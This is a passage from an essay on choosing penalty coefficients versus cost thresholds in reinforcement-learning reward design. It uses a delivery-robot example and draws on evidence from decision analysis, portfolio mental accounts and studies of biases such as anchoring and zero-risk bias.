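| Robots for sale | Range of collisions | Range of deliveries | Correct weights (collisions, deliveries) | Deliveries per collision if the weights stay at 57% and 43% |
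|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 to 9 | 30 to 60 | 57%, 43% | 5 |
| Second year | 4 to 5 | 30 to 60 | 14%, 86% | 40 |

If the manager still says that safety accounts for 57 per cent of the decision, the robot with 4 collisions wins by 57 points to 43. The manager has then given up 30 deliveries to avoid one collision, although their view of collisions hasn't changed.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges of attributes and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. This happened both when people stated the weights directly and when the researchers worked them out statistically, though the error was smaller with the second method. The study's index of adjustment is 0 if people do not change their weights and 1 if they change them by the right amount. Monat (2009),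 in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the results as 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34, and lists several other studies that found weak or negligible adjustment.

These people may not have been careless. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the options change slightly. A manager who says that safety matters more than speed may be thinking of everything that could happen in the building, not of the two robots for sale. That is reasonable, but the scoring method treats the answer as a statement about those two robots.

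A penalty coefficient stated in natural units does not have this problem. "Five deliveries per collision" is right in both years because it doesn't refer to the range. The findings on importance weights therefore don't carry over directly.

But they do apply when an engineer chooses a coefficient by asking how important safety is, or rescales reward and cost before combining them. Suppose an engineer divides deliveries by 100 and collisions by 25, the most the robot can have of each, and gives both a weight of 1. Each collision then counts as much as four deliveries. If the company moves to a quieter building where the robot can have at most 10 collisions, and the engineer divides collisions by 10 instead, each collision counts as much as ten deliveries. The engineer may think the weights still express equal importance.

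The driving audit suggests that some designers choose penalties by a rough sense of importance. In six of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could analyse, the penalty for a crash is 1, 10, 50 or 100 points. Designers may have reached these round numbers by trial and error, but they look more like rough ratings of how bad a crash is than calculated exchange rates.

### Paying the same for more

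Stating a harm in natural units helps only if people can put a consistent price on it. Economists who ask people what they would pay to prevent a harm often find that the answers hardly change with the amount of harm, an effect called scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is about 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

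A designer who turned these answers into a penalty could get almost any coefficient by changing the question. Suppose the delivery manager would give up 15 deliveries to avoid one collision, but only 20 to avoid four. The first answer gives a coefficient of 15 deliveries per collision, and the second gives 5. In the original building, the robot would have about 0.4 collisions with a coefficient of 15 and 4 with a coefficient of 5.

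Some of this drop in value per unit may be reasonable, since the first collision avoided may matter more than the fourth, and a household has limited money to spend on birds. But it is hard to believe that a bird is worth one-ninetieth as much because more birds are in danger. Economists who defend these surveys point to others in which people did offer more to prevent more harm. Even so, a penalty coefficient applies the same penalty to every unit of cost, so a designer who bases it on such answers should ask about several amounts of harm and check that the value per unit stays roughly the same. The same check is useful for survey estimates of the value of a statistical life.

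### Asking about specific changes

Decision analysts have long used a method called swing weighting to address the range problem. They ask how much a particular change in an attribute is worth, rather than how important the attribute is. For the second pair of robots, the manager imagines a robot with the worst of both, 5 collisions and 30 deliveries, and says whether they would first raise deliveries to 60 or cut collisions to 4. If they choose the deliveries, that change gets 100 points, and they then say how many points the other change deserves. A manager who thinks a collision is as bad as losing five deliveries should say about 17, which leads to the correct weights of 86 per cent for deliveries and 14 per cent for collisions.

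Another method is to ask the manager directly for a trade-off. The manager says how many deliveries a robot with 5 collisions would have to make to be as good as one with 4 collisions and 30 deliveries. If the answer is 35, the designer can set the penalty for a collision at five times the reward for a delivery.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights and trade-offs. Direct ratings hardly changed with the range. Monat reports that, on the index of range sensitivity from 0 to 1, Fischer found 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take the range into account when the question makes them compare a change in one attribute with a change in another.

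This is some of the best evidence in favour of coefficients, since people did best on the question that most resembles choosing one. But their result was still 0.7 rather than 1. Someone with a constant exchange rate between collisions and deliveries would adjust their trade-off weights fully to the range and score 1, so the exchange rate people stated changed with the options they were looking at.

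Monat doubts that swing weighting is the right remedy. He asked 42 students and staff at an American university to choose between three cars whose prices differed by less than 1 per cent. With swing weights, 14 per cent ended up preferring a car that was $100 cheaper than another but slightly worse in fuel economy and style. None did when they rated importance in the ordinary way and scored each price on their own scale from terrible to excellent. Two-thirds preferred the ordinary importance question, and some called it more intuitive.

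Monat built the example to show the weakness of scales based only on the available options, and he decided in advance which preference was correct. Someone who prefers $100 to one more mile per gallon and a slightly better-looking car is not obviously mistaken. But his results do suggest that people can find the more accurate question less comfortable to answer.

Some recent proposals bring these ideas to reinforcement learning. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has a language model play the person who wants the task done and state the likely minimum and maximum of each part of the reward. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) ask which of two made-up outcomes is better, rather than asking for weights, and use each answer to rule out about half of the remaining weights.

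For the delivery robot, the method might start by assuming that avoiding a collision is worth between 0 and 16 deliveries. It could ask whether the manager would accept one more collision for eight more deliveries. If the manager says yes, avoiding a collision is worth at most eight deliveries, and the next question offers four. If the manager refuses that, the answer lies between four and eight, and a few more questions would narrow it down to about five. Each answer halves the range, so the method needs few questions, but one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weight. No single weight would be right for a manager whose tradeoff between collisions and deliveries changes with the number of collisions.

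### When the engineer can retrain and look

People in decision analysis experiments usually state their weights once, but an engineer can correct a poor first guess at a penalty coefficient by retraining. This usually takes only a few extra runs when there is one coefficient and the cost is easy to count, so errors in the first guess probably do little lasting damage in such cases.

An engineer who keeps adjusting the coefficient until the robot has 4 collisions has decided that 4 is the right number and could have written it down as a threshold, so they are no longer stating a weight. The coefficient still reflects a separate judgement if the engineer looks at collisions and deliveries together and stops adjusting it when the balance seems right.

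Watching a trained agent also helps only with the situations the engineer watches. Booth and colleagues' participants could retrain as often as time allowed, and about half still submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. Each agent was trained with only one of the 12 possible placements of food and water, so a participant who trained three or four agents never saw most of the placements. The participants' final choice of reward could also depend too heavily on the training method. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm.

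In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the game by how well agents trained on them performed. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order). An engineer who has tuned a penalty by looking at results may therefore have to tune it again after changing a setting unrelated to safety.

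Some harm is also hard to see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the official scores when a robot arm pressed buttons or opened drawers (a correlation of 0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). With only two raters, the exact correlations mean little. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Nobody can see a force in a video, but an engineer who logged it as a cost would have noticed it, whether or not the reward penalised it.

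Penalties for rare harm are even harder to set, because tests will usually record no harm, even with perfect logging. If a car should crash less than once in 2,000 kilometres, an engineer who tests each coefficient for 100 kilometres will probably see no crash, whether the car's crash rate is right at that limit or five times higher. The engineer then has to calculate the penalty from an estimate of how bad a crash is, and won't be able to detect an error in that estimate from test drives.

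## How well people state targets and limits

The errors people make with weights are a reason to prefer thresholds only if people make fewer mistakes when they state a limit. Researchers in finance and decision analysis have studied this question more closely than researchers in reinforcement learning. The closest parallel is in investing, where an adviser can ask a client either how heavily to penalise risk or how large a loss they could bear.

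### Loss limits in investing

In the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, investors want a high expected return and a low variance, which is the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one. One way to balance the two is to choose the mix of assets that maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance

In portfolio choice, the risk-aversion coefficient γ plays the same role as λ, with variance as the cost. *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts* (Das, Markowitz and colleagues, 2010) lets the investor state a limit instead. The investor names a return H and a probability α, and a computer looks for the portfolio with the highest expected return among those with at most an α chance of ending below H. For example, an investor might accept at most a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 10 per cent in a year.

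If some portfolio can meet the limit, there is also a γ that leads to the same portfolio. Let m(γ) be the expected return of the best portfolio for a given γ, and s(γ) its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If returns follow a normal distribution, the matching γ solves

m(γ) + z s(γ) = H

where z depends on α and is −1.645 for a probability of 5 per cent. The computer can try a value of γ, check the equation and adjust γ until it holds, much as the Lagrangian rule searches for λ.

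Das and colleagues work through an example with a bond, a low-risk stock and a high-risk stock, whose expected returns are 5, 10 and 25 per cent. The investor keeps money in three "mental accounts", each with its own purpose and limit.

| Account | Limit | Matching γ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | At most a 5% chance of losing more than 10% | 3.80 | 10.2% |
| Education | At most a 15% chance of losing more than 5% | 2.71 | 12.2% |
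| Bequest | At most a 20% chance of losing more than 15% | 0.88 | 26.4% |

The retirement account holds about 54 per cent bonds, 27 per cent low-risk stock and 19 per cent high-risk stock. Its standard deviation is 12.3 per cent, and 10.2 − 1.645 × 12.3 is about −10, as the investor required.

Few people could say what a γ of 3.80 means, but loss limits also take some thought to interpret. The education account has a smaller loss limit than the retirement account, yet its portfolio is riskier because the investor accepts three times the chance of exceeding that limit.

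Das and colleagues assume that investors are better at stating H and α than γ, but they did not test this. Their reasons are that variance means little to most people and that financial planners already use questionnaires rather than asking for γ. Both reasons are sensible, but a questionnaire can also produce a coefficient. Das and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Barsky and others, who asked people about specific choices and inferred a risk tolerance that matched how those people behaved. A fair test would compare stated limits with coefficients inferred from answers like these, since hardly anyone proposes asking clients to state γ directly.

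They also calculate the cost of a wrong γ. A 30 per cent error costs the retirement investor the equivalent of 0.29 percentage points of return a year, and the bequest investor 0.44. They don't give the cost of a wrong limit, but it can be calculated from the same example. Suppose the retirement investor could bear a loss of 10 per cent but says "5 per cent", and doesn't change the probability. The matching γ rises from 3.8 to 6.8, the expected return falls to 8.1 per cent, and the cost by the same measure is about 0.47 percentage points. Whether limits are the better choice depends on which mistake people make more often, which these calculations don't show.

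Comparisons of the resulting portfolios also can't show whether people state their goals correctly. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2017), in *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk*, allowed for errors in estimating returns and found that, for a wide range of account goals, portfolios built from goals notably outperformed those built from plausible risk-aversion coefficients. This gives advisers a reason to use goals, but a client might still state the wrong one.

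People can also set limits that are impossible to meet. Suppose a cautious client wants at most a 5 per cent chance of losing any money. With the three assets in the example, no portfolio qualifies, since even the one least likely to lose money has about a 12 per cent chance of doing so. Das and colleagues mention, as an illustration, an investor who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of earning less than 10 per cent. With the same three assets, that threshold would have to fall from a 10 per cent gain to a loss of about 2.3 per cent before any portfolio could meet it.

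Both requests sound modest, but a client would have to know the market to see what is wrong with them. Das and colleagues give a procedure for checking in advance whether any portfolio meets a limit. A client who states γ doesn't need this check, because every positive γ leads to some portfolio, though the client may not like it.

### Experiments with weights and targets

Decision analysts have run experiments that come closer to a direct test. They study interactive methods, in which a person states a preference, sees the solution a computer finds, and revises the preference. The preference can be a weight, a trade-off, a target for each objective, or a bound on how bad one objective may get.

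Wallenius (1975), in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, had business students and managers use three methods to plan production, stock and labour for a fictitious company. In one, they stated trade-offs between the objectives. In another, they said which objective they would allow to get worse, and by how much. The third was plain trial and error. Corner and Buchanan (1997), in *Capturing decision maker preference*, gave business undergraduates a problem with three objectives and compared SMART, a standard technique based on importance weights, with two interactive methods.

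Both experiments measured more than one kind of success, which matters because people can like an inaccurate method. Corner and Buchanan examined how well each technique captured people's preferences and, separately, which technique people liked. They also recorded confidence, ease of use and time, according to *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021). Wallenius's 18 students and 18 managers rated their confidence and how easy each method was to use and understand, and named the methods they liked most and least.

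Experiments like these are rare. Afsar and colleagues reviewed 48 tests of interactive methods and found that only 12 involved several people. Another 18 involved a single person, often one of the researchers acting as the user. The review lists what each experiment measured but does not rank the methods. Afsar and colleagues think it is too optimistic to expect one method to be better than another in general, because so much depends on the person and the problem.

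Many specialists reportedly think people find two kinds of question least tiring: picking the best solution from a short list, and stating a target for each objective. This somewhat supports using thresholds, but it is expert opinion, and picking from a short list involves no threshold.

### Targets, bounds and short lists

Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) tested that view in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, with 164 economics and business students in Málaga whose average age was 19. Each student used one of three methods to look for the best balance between three objectives, including the economy and the environment.

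One group of 64 started from a deliberately poor solution and repeatedly picked a better one from a list, until they could not improve one objective without worsening another. A second group of 56 stated a target for each objective. The remaining 44 looked at a current solution and sorted the objectives into those that should improve, those that were fine, and those that could get worse. They could set a bound for each objective that could get worse.

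The ratings in the table run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Measure | List | Targets | Sorting and bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| My preferences were easy to state (first round) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 5.25 |
| The solution reflected them well (first round) | 4.97 | 4.05 | 5.34 |
| I had to work hard to find the final solution | 3.84 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
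| I think the solution I found is the best one | 4.33 | 4.28 | 5.05 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 5.14 | 4.81 | 5.68 |
| Average time, including the questionnaire | 16.1 min | 13.5 min | 14.1 min |

All three groups found their preferences about equally easy to state, and the small differences in the first row could be chance. The groups differed more in their views of the results. Students who stated targets were the least likely to say the solution reflected what they had asked for. They also reported the most work and the least satisfaction, even though they finished soonest. Those who sorted the objectives and set bounds were the most satisfied and confident.

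A likely explanation is that many students set targets that no solution could meet together. One student in the target group complained that the economic objective affected the environmental one too much. For example, suppose the delivery robot's manager asks for 2 collisions and 60 deliveries per shift. The robot can make only 28 deliveries with 2 collisions, and making 60 would cause 9 collisions. The computer has to compromise, using weights the manager never stated. If it treats one collision above target as equal to four deliveries below target, it settles on 5.4 collisions and 46 deliveries, and misses both targets.

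A cost threshold avoids this problem because the designer sets a target only for the cost and lets the algorithm maximise the reward. Setting a threshold is closer to what the third group did. A manager who has seen the robot make 40 deliveries with 4 collisions might ask for more deliveries and allow at most 6 collisions, which would give 49 deliveries. Judging by the students, people are happier with a limit when they set it while looking at a real outcome, which is a reason to show a designer some trained agents before asking for a threshold.

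However, the experiment can't show whether bounds are better than coefficients, because no group stated weights. Each group also worked in a separate session, so differences between sessions might have affected the ratings. Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of quality, too. About 45 per cent of the students in the sorting group and 36 per cent of those who set targets stopped before the fourth round, so some may have been satisfied because they hadn't seen what else was available.

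This evidence applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The students could get several new solutions in fifteen minutes, while a designer may wait days for a retrained agent. The cost in a training problem may also be far less familiar than money or pollution. Researchers could test the question directly by asking one group of designers for a limit on collisions and another how many deliveries they would give up to avoid one collision, then training a robot for each answer. Each designer would then choose a favourite from the full range of possible robots. The better kind of number would be whichever produced robots closer to the favourites. The researchers could separately record how long the designers took to answer and how confident they were.

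### Starting points

People who choose a number by adjusting a starting value often stay too close to that value, a bias called anchoring. It seems a clear risk when people set thresholds. A manager who starts from a limit of 16 collisions and works down may stop at 9, while one who starts from 1 and works up may stop at 4.

The evidence on limits is more favorable than this suggests. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) gave people different starting points in a problem with three objectives and compared where they finished. They found anchoring with the Zionts–Wallenius method, in which people judge options presented by a computer, which infers weights from their answers. The effect was not significant with a free search, which let people explore as they liked. With 84 participants, the experiment may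 have been too small to detect a weak effect, but the result gives no reason to think that stating one's own limits makes anchoring worse. Buchanan and Corner suggest that the method's structure matters, because people who can jump anywhere may find it easier to move away from the starting point.

Anchoring can also affect weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* examines this bias in the procedure that decision analysts use to get weights from trade-offs, and notes that many such procedures do not explicitly account for biases of this kind.

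One remedy that works for both numbers is for the designer to choose each one twice, starting once from a very strict setting and once from a very loose one, and check whether the answers agree. The list method in Málaga instead starts from a solution so poor that nobody would want to stay near it.

### Targets that are too easy

A limit can also be so loose that the person misses a better option. Suppose the manager says that 9 collisions and 40 deliveries would be good enough, and the computer stops at the first robot that meets both targets. The manager may get a robot with exactly those numbers, even though another makes 40 deliveries with only 4 collisions and a third makes 60 deliveries with 9.

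Constrained reinforcement learning prevents part of this mistake. With a threshold of 9, the algorithm keeps improving the reward and should find the robot that makes 60 deliveries. But it doesn't favour fewer collisions once the robot is within the threshold. In the original building, deliveries stop increasing at 25 collisions, so with a threshold of 30, a robot that makes 100 deliveries with 30 collisions scores the same as one that makes 100 with 25. A designer can make the safer robot score higher by adding even a tiny penalty coefficient to the constrained problem.

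A threshold of 20 wastes nothing in this sense, but the manager might choose a tighter one with more information. The robot makes about 89 deliveries at 20 collisions and 80 at 16, so avoiding four collisions would mean only about 9 fewer deliveries. The manager can't see this just from knowing that the robot meets its limit. But the multiplier at this limit is about 2.2 deliveries per collision, so a manager who sees it and thinks a collision is worse than that would know the threshold is too loose.

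People may not look for such improvements once they have a result they can accept. Afsar and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that people who use interactive methods on real problems stop after surprisingly few rounds. One explanation they mention is that people react differently to losses and gains. Once every improvement in one objective means a loss in another, comparing solutions becomes stressful and people are relieved to stop.

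A limit on the probability of a bad outcome can hide how bad that outcome might be. In the example by Das and colleagues, the bequest account has a 20 per cent chance of losing more than 15 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of losing more than 25 per cent, so about three-quarters of the failures are at least ten points worse than the limit. An investor who thought only about the limit might expect most failures to be just past it. Das and colleagues tabulate the chance that each portfolio will return less than each of many thresholds, and a designer could tabulate the chance of exceeding various numbers of collisions per shift before accepting a limit.

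### The attraction of zero

People often give up more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a larger risk by a greater amount. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. It is a particular danger for thresholds because zero is an easy limit to state and defend.

Suppose the delivery company has two identical buildings. In each shift, the robot in the first makes 20 deliveries and has 1 collision, and the robot in the second makes 40 deliveries and has 4 collisions. The company is willing to lose 20 deliveries per shift to improve safety. It could set the first robot's threshold to zero, which would stop deliveries in that building and prevent one collision, or it could lower the second robot's threshold from 4 to 1, which would prevent three. A manager who wanted a collision-free building would choose the first option, and two more people would be hit per shift than under the second.

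A single penalty coefficient for both buildings would avoid this, whereas with thresholds someone has to compare the buildings deliberately.

But some people have good reasons to prefer zero. A company with no collisions in its building might save on insurance, warning signs and accident investigators, and nobody would have to argue about which collisions were acceptable. The company gets these benefits only by eliminating the last collision, so they can justify an extra sacrifice. Wagner and colleagues' argument for a threshold of zero as a direction for training doesn't depend on the bias either. A preference for zero reflects the bias when someone gives up a lot to reach zero but can't name any such benefit.

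### Very small probabilities

A limit on serious harm usually has to be a very small probability, and few people have a good sense of the difference between one in 100 and one in 1,000. The table shows the possible effect in the investment example, where the retirement investor's loss limit stays at 10 per cent and only the accepted chance of exceeding it changes.

| Accepted chance of losing more than 10% | Matching γ | Expected return |
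|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 12.7% |
| 5% | 3.8 | 10.2% |
| 1% | 7.1 | 8.0% |
| 0.1% | 21 | 6.3% |

An investor who says "one in 1,000" but only means "very unlikely" gets a γ almost three times as high as one who says "one in 100", and an expected return 1.7 percentage points a year lower. The lower rows are also the least reliable, because they assume the normal distribution is accurate for extreme losses, and it often isn't.

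A designer can make small probabilities easier to judge by turning them into waiting times. For a robot that works one shift a day, a serious accident in one shift out of 1,000 means about one every three years, while one in 100 means three or four a year. Most people would react very differently to those two statements, even if the probabilities had seemed similar. The calculation has to cover the whole fleet, because 500 such robots with one accident in 1,000 shifts would have an accident every two days.

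The difficulty remains with a penalty coefficient. A designer who puts a price on a fatal accident doesn't have to state an acceptable probability, but the value of a statistical life also depends on people's judgements of small risks. Someone who can't tell a risk of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 will give an unreliable price for the difference.
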